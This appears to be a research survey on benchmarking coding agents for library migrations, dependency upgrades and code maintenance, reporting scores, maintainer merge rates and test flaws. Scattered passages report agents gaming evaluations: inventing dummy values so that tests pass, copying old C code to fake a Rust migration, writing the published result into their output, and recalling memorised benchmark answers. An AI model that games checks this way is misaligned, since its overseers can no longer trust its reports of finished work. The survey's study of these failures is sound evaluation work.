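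The researchers tested the tool on 717 replacements in 175 projects, almost none of which had used the new library before. They chose projects whose tests run at least 80% of the code. With GPT-4o alone, all the tests that had passed before still passed in 27% of cases, and the repairs raised this to 32%. The researchers then tried to finish 43 of the failures by hand and succeeded with 24. For the median of those 24, the tool had already made 73% of the line changes. That figure excludes the 19 they couldn't finish and, like Google's character counts, doesn't measure effort.

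On 15 of the tasks, GitHub Copilot, a general agent running the same model as MigrateLib (GPT-4o), did better than MigrateLib on six, worse on seven and equally well on two. Fifteen tasks are too few to support firm conclusions, and the sample favoured the agent. MigrateLib had got more than 80% of tests to pass in only two of the sampled tasks, compared with over half of the full set, so the agent had more room than usual to improve on it. However, an agent relies on the model to decide what to do next, so it may gain more from a better model than a fixed procedure does.

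### Visible tests and hidden tests

Scores are much higher with newer models and simpler tasks. For *TimeMachine-bench*, Fujii, Morishita and colleagues (2026) installed old Python projects twice, once with the libraries available when the code was written and once with those available on 31 July 2025. Of the projects whose tests passed with the old libraries, 36.8% failed at least one test with the new ones.

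The researchers selected 100 broken projects that a person could repair without going back to older libraries. Agents could run the tests up to ten times. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, got all the tests to pass in 99 projects. GPT-5 did so in 91 and GPT-4o in 76.

The tasks were mostly small. The median repair changed two lines, and the person who checked the tasks fixed 64 of them in under 15 minutes each. The researchers left out anything that took more than two hours, and they describe the results as an optimistic upper bound for real work.

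The agents could also see the tests they had to pass. In one project, the new version of a library had moved some constants (fixed values the program needs). Claude Sonnet 4 looked in several places, failed to find them and made up dummy values. The tests still passed because none of them depended on the real values. The researchers did not let agents edit the tests. They note that MigrationBench, a 2025 benchmark for upgrading programs from Java 8, has no such restriction. Their tasks otherwise resemble its "maximal" setting, in which an agent updates the libraries as well as the Java version.

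Luo and colleagues hid the tests from the agent in their study of dependency upgrades, which includes js-wacz. Their 203 tasks cover five groups of programming languages and tools, and each comes from an upgrade that a bot started and a person had to finish. The agent gets the old project, an instruction to upgrade and an hour to work. The researchers then add the tests that the project's developers updated for the new version.

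They checked every task in four ways to make sure that the tests measured the upgrade:

- The original project works.
- The upgrade without the developer's repair fails.
- The upgrade with the repair passes.
- The repair without the upgrade fails.

Only 203 of 4,660 candidates survived the selection. The last check matters because otherwise an agent might pass without upgrading anything.

GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot CLI did best, solving 100 of the 203 tasks (49.3%). The same model solved 99 in OpenAI's Codex but only 70 in Claude Code, so the harness around a model can matter as much as the model. Claude Opus 4.8's best result was 88 tasks.

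Agents commonly failed by updating some of the affected files and missing others. The researchers therefore wrote extra instructions telling the agent to read the migration guide, search the whole project for affected code and test its changes. These instructions raised the best score to about 57% and Codex's score to about 52%. The researchers wrote them after studying failures on the same tasks, so the gain could be smaller on other tasks.

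Hidden tests may explain some of the difference between 99% and 49%, since a visible failure points an agent to the problem, but the tasks also differ. Fujii and colleagues removed the hardest repairs, while Luo and colleagues kept only upgrades in which the bot's change was not enough. Nobody has run the same tasks both with and without visible tests. Most companies would let an agent see their existing tests, but as with js-wacz, an upgrade can require changes to the tests too.

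A company that uses the same library in hundreds of programs might prefer a reusable rule, such as an OpenRewrite recipe, to hundreds of separate edits. *Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates* (2026) had agents write such rules for Java. Using the tool JavaParser, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 84 well-formed rules, of which 66 (79%) led to a successful build. The 79% excludes attempts that produced no well-formed rule. DeepSeek v3.2 wrote 148 well-formed rules with the same tool, so if both models had the same tasks, Gemini's rules repaired at most 45% of them (66 of 148).

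### Whole programs and different processors

Measuring migrations only with a program's old tests lets an agent get full marks by doing nothing, because the unmigrated program still passes them.

*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) has 20 tasks, each of which requires an agent to replace the language, framework, platform or build tools of an entire open-source project. Agents had 6 to 30 hours per task, and each result was checked in three stages. First, a model compared the old and new code to see whether the old technology was gone. Second, the new version had to pass a fixed set of tests based on the original program's behaviour, with an average of more than 6,000 tests per task. Third, six other agents had an hour each to find any remaining difference and prove it with a test that the original passed and the new version failed.

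Only 28 of 520 attempts passed all three stages, but the 520 include attempts by weaker models and attempts in settings that allowed little reasoning. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 5 of the 20 tasks in its best setting.

In 30 attempts, the agent passed all the fixed tests but did not produce a migration that the first check would accept. Some agents pass this way by copying the old C code under a new file name, or by writing a thin layer of Rust that calls it. In five of the 30, all from a task to move a text converter called cmark from C to Rust, the agents wrote real Rust but copied the C line by line, including its manual memory management. The result works, but it lacks the memory safety that is the usual reason to choose Rust. Two software researchers independently judged 156 of the attempts and agreed with the model's verdict in 90% of cases. Where they disagreed, the model was nearly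 always stricter.

Of the 340 genuine migrations, meaning attempts that passed the first check, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed tests, but only 26% passed them all. The last few failures could be serious. Four different models, moving a website to a new framework, failed the same single test out of 21,769. The old home page's address ended in `/#/` and the new one's ended in `/`, which would break existing bookmarks and shared links.

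Other researchers have tested migrations between PyTorch and JAX, two libraries for building AI models. Most published AI code uses PyTorch and runs on graphics processors (GPUs), while Google's AI chips, called TPUs, usually run JAX. *XStack* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that TPUs made up 18% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but only 4.2% of the code released with machine-learning papers in 2024 used JAX. A laboratory with TPUs therefore has to rewrite much of the published code it wants to use.

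Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested only the change of library in *T2J-BENCH*, keeping the code on GPUs. They gave agents 63 projects and scored the results from 0 to 1, with partial credit. They ran the new code on a machine without PyTorch, the old library, to catch agents that secretly called it. The best standard agent, Claude Opus 5 in a harness called OpenCode, scored 0.676, while the researchers' own solutions scored 0.980. The agent scored 0.927 for structure but only 0.670 for producing the same numbers, so, as with the missing `commit`, code with the right structure could still behave differently.

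Telling the agent to keep working made its code worse. The code's score fell to 0.628 after a second round and about 0.60 after a third. Feng and colleagues got a better score, 0.723, with the same model by using a harness that repeatedly runs the original program beside the new one and uses the differences to guide the next edit. Companies could use this method because the original program is available in almost any migration.

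In November 2026, Cai and colleagues reported a test that changed the processor as well as the library. Seven agents each had to port 20 PyTorch projects to JAX and get them running on an empty TPU machine. An agent passed if its code could repeat the project's main experiment and reach the expected result. If it failed, the researchers told it which experiment they were grading and let it try again, but it could change only the script that starts the experiment.

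Claude Opus 5 passed 15 of the 20 projects, GPT-5.6-sol passed nine, and every other agent passed eight or fewer. Opus ran the experiment to the end and compared its result with the published one before handing in its work. On one project, GPT-5.6-sol estimated that a full run would take a few hours and handed in the code without trying it. Opus cost an average of $92 per project, compared with $16 for GPT-5.6-sol. For a company, the extra checking would probably be worth paying for, because even $92 is little compared with the cost of an engineer's time.

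### The same attempts under stricter checks

Studies that score the same attempts in several ways give the best evidence that the choice of measure affects the results, because the models and tasks stay the same. Each column in the table adds a condition to those in the previous column.

| Attempts | Loosest check | Stricter check | Strictest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues: 314 migrations by GPT-4o | At least one change is right: 94% | Every required change is right: 75% | No other edits that could alter behaviour: 57% |
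| *Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates*: 141 rules by GPT-5.4-mini | The program compiles: 45% | It also passes its tests: 27% | – |
| Hong and colleagues: 520 attempts by eight models | All fixed tests pass: 23% | The migration is real: 17% | Six agents find no difference: 5% |
| Cai and colleagues: 140 attempts by seven agents | The code reaches the target result: 59% | The result comes from the right experiment: 48% | No cheating, and the trained model loads into the original code: 31% |

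Compiling is the weakest of these measures. The bicycle program without `commit` would start normally and still lose every hire.

Comparing an agent's edits with a developer's can catch errors that no test covers, but it requires a developer to have already done the migration. Reviewers must also judge whether edits that differ from the developer's are correct. Islam and colleagues had to revise their guidelines after their reviewers initially disagreed about this.

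Passing tests is the most practical measure for a company if the tests are good enough, but often they aren't. Of the 314 migrations in that study, only 25 had usable tests that ran the changed code. GPT-4o passed in 64% of those, but 25 cases are too few to tell us much about the rest. Requiring tests to run 80% of the code, as the researchers did for MigrateLib, excludes the projects with the least test coverage. But as at Airbnb, high coverage doesn't guarantee that the tests check the results.

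In the TPU study, the stricter checks exposed some cheating. One agent wrote the published result into its output next to its own, and another tested its model on its training data. But in 21 of the 56 results that the judges rejected, the agent had broken a rule of the second attempt by rebuilding code it was supposed to leave alone. A company would normally want the agent to fix that code, so the 31% may understate how many of these migrations agents could finish in practice.

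The strictest score can also be harsher than a company needs. Bun's port to Rust would probably have failed the six-agent check because of its known regressions, but Anthropic shipped it and Bun's developers fixed the faults as they found them. That approach is riskier with a library such as zlib, one of the projects in the 20 tasks, because many other programs use it to compress data and a small difference could break them all.

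## Passing the tests and being accepted by a maintainer

Agents also do maintenance jobs smaller than migrations, such as fixing bugs and updating documentation. After such a change passes the tests, a maintainer still has to accept it. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written fixes that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified. AI companies had routinely quoted this benchmark when they released new models.

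### How SWE-bench grades a fix

SWE-bench, published in 2023, consists of issues that programmers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. One of them comes from Django, a framework for building websites. When someone tried to log in without a username, Django still searched its database for a matching user. The developers' repair was to stop before the search:

```python
if username is None or password is None:
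    return
```

An agent gets the text of the issue and the project as it was before the repair, but not the repair or the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the grading uses two sets of tests. The tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. For the Django issue, such a test could attempt a login without a username and count the database queries. The tests in the second set pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, so a failure means the agent has caused a regression. The agent gets credit only if every test in both sets passes.

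Some of the original tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the tasks themselves. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

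The most common fault was a test that depended on a detail missing from the issue. One task concerns a tool that draws diagrams of Python code but ignored the types that programmers had noted in it. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original developer chose, so an agent that solved the problem with a function of another name would fail. Other tests covered work that agents had not been asked to do. A change to the mathematics library SymPy had dealt with three issues, but agents received the text of only one and had to pass the tests for all three.

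About 82 of the full 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty, so an agent that knew only the issue and the code could hardly have scored much above 84%.

Some models had information that the issues didn't contain, because the issues and their repairs are public and AI companies train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the option from Django's release notes. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question other models to find out what they had memorized. Given a fragment of the login issue, GPT-5.2 reproduced the repair shown above. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of other repairs word for word.

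OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks, but later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If that is right, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, since the sound ones make up only 70%. This is possible because some of the broken tasks have tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, so faulty tests can raise a score as well as lower it.

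### METR's study with maintainers

METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models, from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to find out whether any good fixes had failed the tests. That had happened for only one of the 27 issues involved. The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each one.

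Maintainers can disagree about the same change, and one maintainer can be stricter on some days than others. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the human-written fixes that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose fixes they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

After this adjustment, merge rates averaged about 24 percentage points below the automatic scores. The five models passed the tests on about 56% of the issues, so maintainers would have merged fixes for a little over 30%. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points.

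The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes were badly written, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke a different part of the program. Some did not fix the bug, even though they passed every test.

The balance between these reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing fixes didn't work. Claude Opus 4 failed fewer tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and many of its additional passing fixes fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models. This pattern is fairly encouraging, because a reviewer can usually get untidy code corrected more easily than a fix based on a misunderstanding.

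METR does not conclude that agents cannot satisfy maintainers. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor reads the reviewer's comments and tries again. The human-written repairs were the versions projects had finally merged, so they already included any such revisions. METR also expects better instructions would solve many of the quality problems.

Other features of the study could have moved the result in either direction. The maintainers excused missing tests, which they would normally ask for. But they reviewed without the project's automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human repairs. METR found weak evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but this mostly disappears when only models that led the benchmark at release are compared. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old, so "roughly half" may no longer be accurate.

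### Maintainers' standards as grading rules

Maintainer review of every change is slow, and it has to be repeated for each new model. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to turn maintainers' standards into rules that a computer can apply. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each.

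For every task, the maintainer lists criteria and marks some as blockers, meaning that failing any one would stop the merge. The rest cover matters such as readability, which would not necessarily keep a change out. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. If it passes them all, its score depends on the criteria it meets and their weights.

Ordinary tests check whether the fix works. The agent must also write its own tests, which the grader runs on the old, broken code, where they should fail. If they pass, they don't detect the bug. Other rules limit which files the agent may touch and how many lines it may change. Language models judge style and adapt the benchmark's tests to the names the agent has chosen, which avoids failures like the one over `get_annotation`.

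In one task, the agent has to route all of a program's warnings through a new function, `LOG_WARNING`. Here is a simplified version of what Claude Opus 4.8 did with a two-line warning, followed by what the maintainer wanted.

```cpp
// Claude Opus 4.8
LOG_WARNING() << "This option deletes names.\n";
std::cerr << "Use it only on old files.\n";

// The maintainer
LOG_WARNING() << "This option deletes names.\n"
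              << "Use it only on old files.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so no ordinary test would distinguish them. But if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the agent's version would send half of each warning to the file and still print the other half on the screen. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the agent's change scored zero.

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on FrontierCode's 100 hardest tasks, 34.3%. By late October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on version 1.1. If that figure also covers the 100 hardest tasks, the ones charted in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the best score rose by about 20 points in less than five months. The comparison is rough because the benchmark changed in between, and version 1.1 gives zero to any attempt that looked up the solution online.

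Cognition released a harder version on 27 October. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that the model solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than before, and the tasks have 43% more blocking criteria. Many of the criteria concern thoroughness. For example, an issue might describe a bug in one place when similar code nearby has the same bug, and the agent has to fix both.

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
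|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The weaker models' scores fell much more on the harder tasks. Kimi K3 was about 10 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on version 1.1 and is 28 points behind on version 2.0. A company that chose a cheaper model based on the older scores could be disappointed by how it handles larger jobs.

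Failed attempts count as zero and successful ones as 100% at most, so a score of 45.5% means that at least 45.5% of the changes clear every blocker. The actual share could be a good deal higher, so the score doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the changes.

The blockers may also be stricter than real maintainers. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, Cognition's model solution differs from the change that the project merged. Checks of the merged changes often found missed edge cases, so some of those changes might themselves fail the benchmark. A human baseline like METR's 68% would show how strict the rules are, but Lu and colleagues don't give one. Cognition, which sells its own agent, keeps the tasks private so that models can't learn the answers, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to check the grading.

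All of these benchmarks use open-source code, but Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private code licensed from companies. In one of its ten tasks, a billing service has been sending invoices without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, others use an outside tax service, and a few collect no tax. Certain customers are exempt regardless of what the business does. The agent has to handle all of these cases correctly from a short description.

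Eight combinations of model and harness attempted every task eight times. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts, GPT-6 Astra in Codex in 33.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the lowest scorer, in 16.2%. The top two are only four successful attempts apart on ten tasks, so their order means little. The low scores overall are more informative, although the benchmark tests how the code behaves, not whether the company's engineers would want to keep it.

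### Merge rates in public projects

Maintainers of public projects now routinely accept or reject agents' pull requests, and researchers can count the results. The main source is AIDev, a collection of 932,791 agent pull requests from 116,211 repositories, according to *VeeReview* (2026). Most studies use a smaller set of 33,596 pull requests from projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. Nearly all of these pull requests date from the first seven months of 2025.

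*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) found that projects merged 71.5% of this smaller set. The rate was 84% for documentation, 79% for changes to the automatic checks and 74% for changes to how a program is built. Bug fixes had the second-lowest rate, at 64%, and attempts to make programs faster had the lowest, at 55%. The study's figures for each agent imply a rate of about 71% for new features.

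The same study's results for individual agents mostly contradict the idea that agents are worse at fixing bugs than at writing features.

| Agent | Documentation | New features | Bug fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 92% | 81% | 82% |
| Cursor | 74% | 60% | 68% |
| Claude Code | 75% | 57% | 57% |
| Devin | 71% | 54% | 43% |
| GitHub Copilot | 61% | 38% | 42% |

Only Devin had a lower merge rate for fixes than for features. Fixes have a lower rate overall because Copilot and Devin, the two agents with the lowest merge rates, wrote 40% of the fixes but only a quarter of the features. Every agent had its highest merge rate for documentation, which may be because documentation is easier to write or because reviewers are less strict about it.

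Copilot's figures look worse than they should because pull requests that were still open count as unmerged. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) included only closed pull requests on which someone other than the creator had commented, and Copilot's merge rate among these was 68%. Projects merged 82.1% of the documentation changes, 66.1% of the features and 66.0% of the fixes, so the gap between fixes and features disappears here too. In Android projects, fixes did better than features, according to *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents* (2026).

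Neither study lists dependency updates separately, but *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) does, for 9,428 agent pull requests in popular Python projects up to November 2025. It divides the time each project had been using agents into four equal periods. Dependency updates and documentation each had merge rates of at least 80% in most periods, while the rates for new functions were mostly between 60% and 80%.

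That is a good rate, but people do better. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) covers 349,156 pull requests, opened between January 2025 and May 2026, that changed infrastructure code, the files that describe an organisation's servers, networks and access rights. Some agents submit pull requests openly. Other times, a developer submits an agent's work under their own name, and only traces in the saved history show that an agent was involved.

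Projects merged 87.4% of this unannounced agent work, compared with 78.9% of human pull requests and 76.3% of announced agent pull requests. But developers tend to use agents in projects that merge most of what they receive. Within the same project, unannounced agent work was merged 4.0 percentage points less often than human work, and announced agent work 10.4 points less often. Copilot's changes were merged more often when a developer submitted them (86.6%) than when Copilot opened the pull request itself (70.3%), probably in part because developers check changes before putting their names to them.

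Within the same project, unannounced agent upgrades to new versions were merged 11.6 percentage points less often than human upgrades. The difference was about a point or less for new infrastructure, changed settings and fixes, though the result for fixes is more tentative.

Timing explains part of the gap. Barrak and colleagues examined ten of the rejected upgrades. Automatic clean-up had closed four for inactivity, and newer updates had replaced another three. Update bots have the same problem on a larger scale. Projects merged only 51.8% of the bots' pull requests, and later versions had replaced about 70% of the rejected ones.

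### What merges and rejections tell us

Most rejections give little indication of whether the code was good. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected agent pull requests and found a clear failure by the agent, such as a failed test, in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were duplicates, had gone stale or had another process problem. The remaining third had no visible reason for rejection.

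Ehsani and colleagues found a similar pattern in 600 rejected pull requests. No person had engaged with 38% of them, and for 23% someone had already proposed the same work. About 17% had failed the automatic checks, and reviewers had called only 6% wrong or incomplete.

Bug fixes may go unmerged because of faulty code somewhat more often. In *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), 18.1% of 326 unmerged fixes had failed tests and 15.3% were wrong or incomplete. The other two-thirds or so went unmerged for other reasons, in many cases because another pull request had already fixed the bug.

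A merge is also weak evidence of quality if nobody looked at the code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests had no record of a human review. Review has since become more common, at least in the projects sampled for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), where the share of agent pull requests that got no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the rate for human ones.

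Light review probably helps explain Codex's high merge rate. Peralta and colleagues inspected 167 merged Codex pull requests and found only one in which a reviewer had visibly stepped in. Reviewers had asked for revisions or made corrections themselves in 29 of 49 Copilot pull requests. However, Codex's changes seem to have held up. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found that projects later reversed them about half as often as human changes.

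Public projects merged around two-thirds of agents' bug fixes, while by METR's unadjusted figure, maintainers accepted less than half of the fixes that had passed the tests. These results are compatible because developers in public projects choose which bugs to give an agent and can discard a bad attempt before anyone else sees it. The agent can also revise its work after a review, and some projects merge without a review. METR's figure is therefore the better guide to what an agent produces unaided, and the public merge rates are closer to what a team can expect when people select and correct the work.

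Tests and merge rates would miss some of the most important mistakes in dependency updates. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined the library versions that agents and people had added or updated in the popular AIDev projects. Agents chose a version with a publicly known security hole 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. In 87% of the cases where agents chose a vulnerable version, a safe one was already available.

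These vulnerabilities were also harder to fix. The nearest safe version was a major release, the type most likely to contain breaking changes, in 37% of the agents' cases and 13% of the people's. The comparison is loose because the agents and people were doing different tasks. A program with a vulnerable library usually runs normally and passes its tests, and a reviewer who sees only a new version number has no reason to object unless they look up that version.

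## What happens when agents keep changing the same code

Coding agents succeed less often when they build on their own earlier changes than when they build on code that people wrote. In tests from 2026, this happened mainly because the earlier changes had left something broken, which the agents rarely noticed or repaired. Untidy code seems to matter less, though researchers disagree about how much.

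### How one mistake leads to the next

Unidiff is a Python library that reads diffs, which list the lines that differ between two versions of a file. Researchers asked Claude Code, running the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to add a way to read a diff from a piece of text. Here is the agent's solution, then the developer's, slightly simplified.

```python
# The agent
return PatchSet(text.splitlines())

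# The developer
return PatchSet(StringIO(text))
```

`StringIO` makes the text behave like an open file. `splitlines` cuts it into lines but drops the newline characters, so the agent's version failed the tests, which the agent could not see.

The researchers then asked the agent for a similar feature in another part of the library. It used `StringIO` and succeeded when it started from the developer's code, but reused `splitlines` and failed again when it started from its own.

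A benchmark such as SWE-bench would count one failure and one success here, because it starts every task from code that people wrote. A team that had kept the agent's first change would have had two failures. In maintenance, each change builds on the previous one, so scores on single tasks can't show how well a program holds up.

### The same task from two starting points

The unidiff example comes from SWE-Maintain, a benchmark from October 2026. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe its 100 episodes from 50 Python projects. Each episode contains three changes the project's developers made, in their original order. Most are small, with a median of 17 changed lines.

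Agents did the second and third tasks of each episode twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from their own. The instructions, model and tests were the same both times. Pan and colleagues had already checked that the developers' changes kept passing the tests for earlier tasks, apart from a few tests that a later change deliberately made obsolete. So if an agent's version failed an earlier test, the agent's code was the cause.

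Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of runs. Agents solved the new task in about 46% of runs that started from the developers' code and 40% of runs that started from their own, a drop of 5.6 points. When the tests for all earlier tasks also had to pass, the drop was 14.0 points. Chance is unlikely to explain these drops. On the first task, where both runs start from the same code, the results differed by only 1.8 points, in the opposite direction. The gap in solving the new task grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

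Pan and colleagues then split the cases by whether the agent's starting code already failed earlier tests.

| Agent's starting code | Pairs of runs | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from agent's code | Change in solving the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

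About two-thirds of the agents' starting points were already failing earlier tests, and agents almost never fixed those failures. The 1.9% is low partly because inherited failures count against the new run, even though nobody asked the agent to fix them. But agents also did worse on the new task itself when they started from broken code.

Many of these failures come from earlier tasks that the agent never completed correctly, rather than from working code that it later broke. At the second task, the only earlier tests are those for the first task, which agents had got wrong in about 57% of attempts. In 28% of all cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task. A maintainer would normally reject such work, so the 14-point drop shows what happens when nobody checks an agent's changes before the next task begins. The drop would probably be smaller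 with better models, because neither of the two in the study, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was among the strongest available in October 2026.

### When the inherited code is sound

In the 647 pairs where the agent's starting code passed all earlier tests, agents did about as well starting from their own code as from the developers'. This suggests that the gap isn't simply due to agents' code being harder to work with. Earlier changes had happened to solve the next task in only ten cases, and Pan and colleagues found that leaving these out made no real difference.

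They then measured six properties of the agents' earlier changes, including their size, their complexity and how far they strayed from the files that the developers had edited. None of these predicted when an agent would fail on its own code but succeed on the developers'. This is weak evidence by itself because such cases occurred only 36 times. Together with the even results on sound code, it suggests that agents do worse on their own code mainly because their earlier changes broke its behaviour. However, three small changes may be too few for untidiness to build up.

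*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result. Its experiments, called CodeThread, used 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. The researchers deleted the contents of certain functions, had an agent write them again, and kept only the versions that passed the project's existing tests. The agent then tried to solve the benchmark's original issue twice, once with its own functions in the code and once with the human-written ones.

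Agents did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons across models and benchmarks, by up to 13.1 points. In 454 cases, the agent solved the issue in only one of the two versions of the code, and in 64% of those cases it was the human-written version.

Part of this gap may come from memorization. OpenAI found that some models can reproduce the published repairs for SWE-bench tasks, and those repairs fit the original human code exactly. However, the developers' code in SWE-Maintain could have had the same advantage, and the gap there disappeared when the agents' code was sound.

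The size of the tasks may explain more of the difference. On bug fixes, the CodeThread gap averaged about 4 points across the four models. That is just within the margin of error of SWE-Maintain's 1.4-point drop on sound code, which could plausibly be as large as 4.0 points. The CodeThread gap was about twice as large for refactoring (reorganising code without changing its behaviour), and SWE-Maintain excludes pure refactoring.

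In both studies, standard measures of code quality, such as length and complexity, explain little. The best clue Patel and colleagues found was a change in how a function handled bad input or errors. For example, a human-written function might raise an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version returns an empty result. Existing tests often don't cover this behavior, but later code may rely on it. Such differences made the agent more likely to succeed only on the human version. But an AI judge traced the later failure to one of them in only about a fifth of the cases it examined, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

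In a similar case from SWE-Maintain, an agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The developer made the old name work throughout the file, while the agent replaced it only where the task required. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. But code that developers added later also used `xrange`, and on the third task the agent's version failed eight of ten tests. If the project had been using the agent's version, whoever added that code would probably have noticed the missing name.

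### What untidy code costs

Agents' code gets messier as they extend it. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write 36 programs from scratch and then extend them in several stages. One program, a tool for searching code, handles only Python files at first, then more languages, then more complicated searches. The agents see a description of what the program should do but never the tests.

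The best of 15 models, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the 196 stages, and no model got through any program without a failure. An early mistake can cause failures at all the later stages, because the tests from earlier stages run again at each one. Counting only the tests added at each stage, GPT-5.5 passed at 28.1% of stages.

In 77% of the runs, more of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complicated. One function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, with nearly identical code for each of seven options. Redundant code increased in about three-quarters of the runs. By the researchers' measures, agents' code was 2.3 times as redundant as code in 473 human projects. The comparison is rough because it compares small new programs with established ones.

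Orlanski and colleagues also tried telling three models to avoid common forms of clutter. With GPT-5.5, the share of complexity in complicated functions fell from 49% to 21%, but the share of stages passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. That drop is only 11 stages, so some of it could be luck. Still, none of the three models passed more stages with the instruction, which suggests that clutter wasn't causing the failures. The code started out cleaner but in most cases still got worse from stage to stage.

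Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that structure does matter, because an agent that structures its code badly will find each later change harder. In their benchmark, *SWE-CI*, agents repeat a stretch of a real project's history, averaging 71 saved changes over 233 days. One agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, then a second edits the code, and they repeat this for up to 20 rounds.

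Most of the 20 models caused at least one regression in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both Claude Opus, avoided regressions in over half. All 20 also wrote code that scored worse than the human solutions on a maintainability index, although most did better on formatting and naming.

These results don't show that bad structure caused the regressions, because no agent did the same later tasks on human-written code. Chen and colleagues note that later rounds are also harder because agents deal with the easy requirements first. The agents also couldn't run tests while they worked, so they had to find mistakes by reading the code.

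Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, tested the effect of tidy code more directly. They used AI agents to create a clean and a messy version of each of six programs, with both versions behaving the same way. The messy versions had more duplicated code, unused code and very long functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on each version, for a total of 660 attempts.

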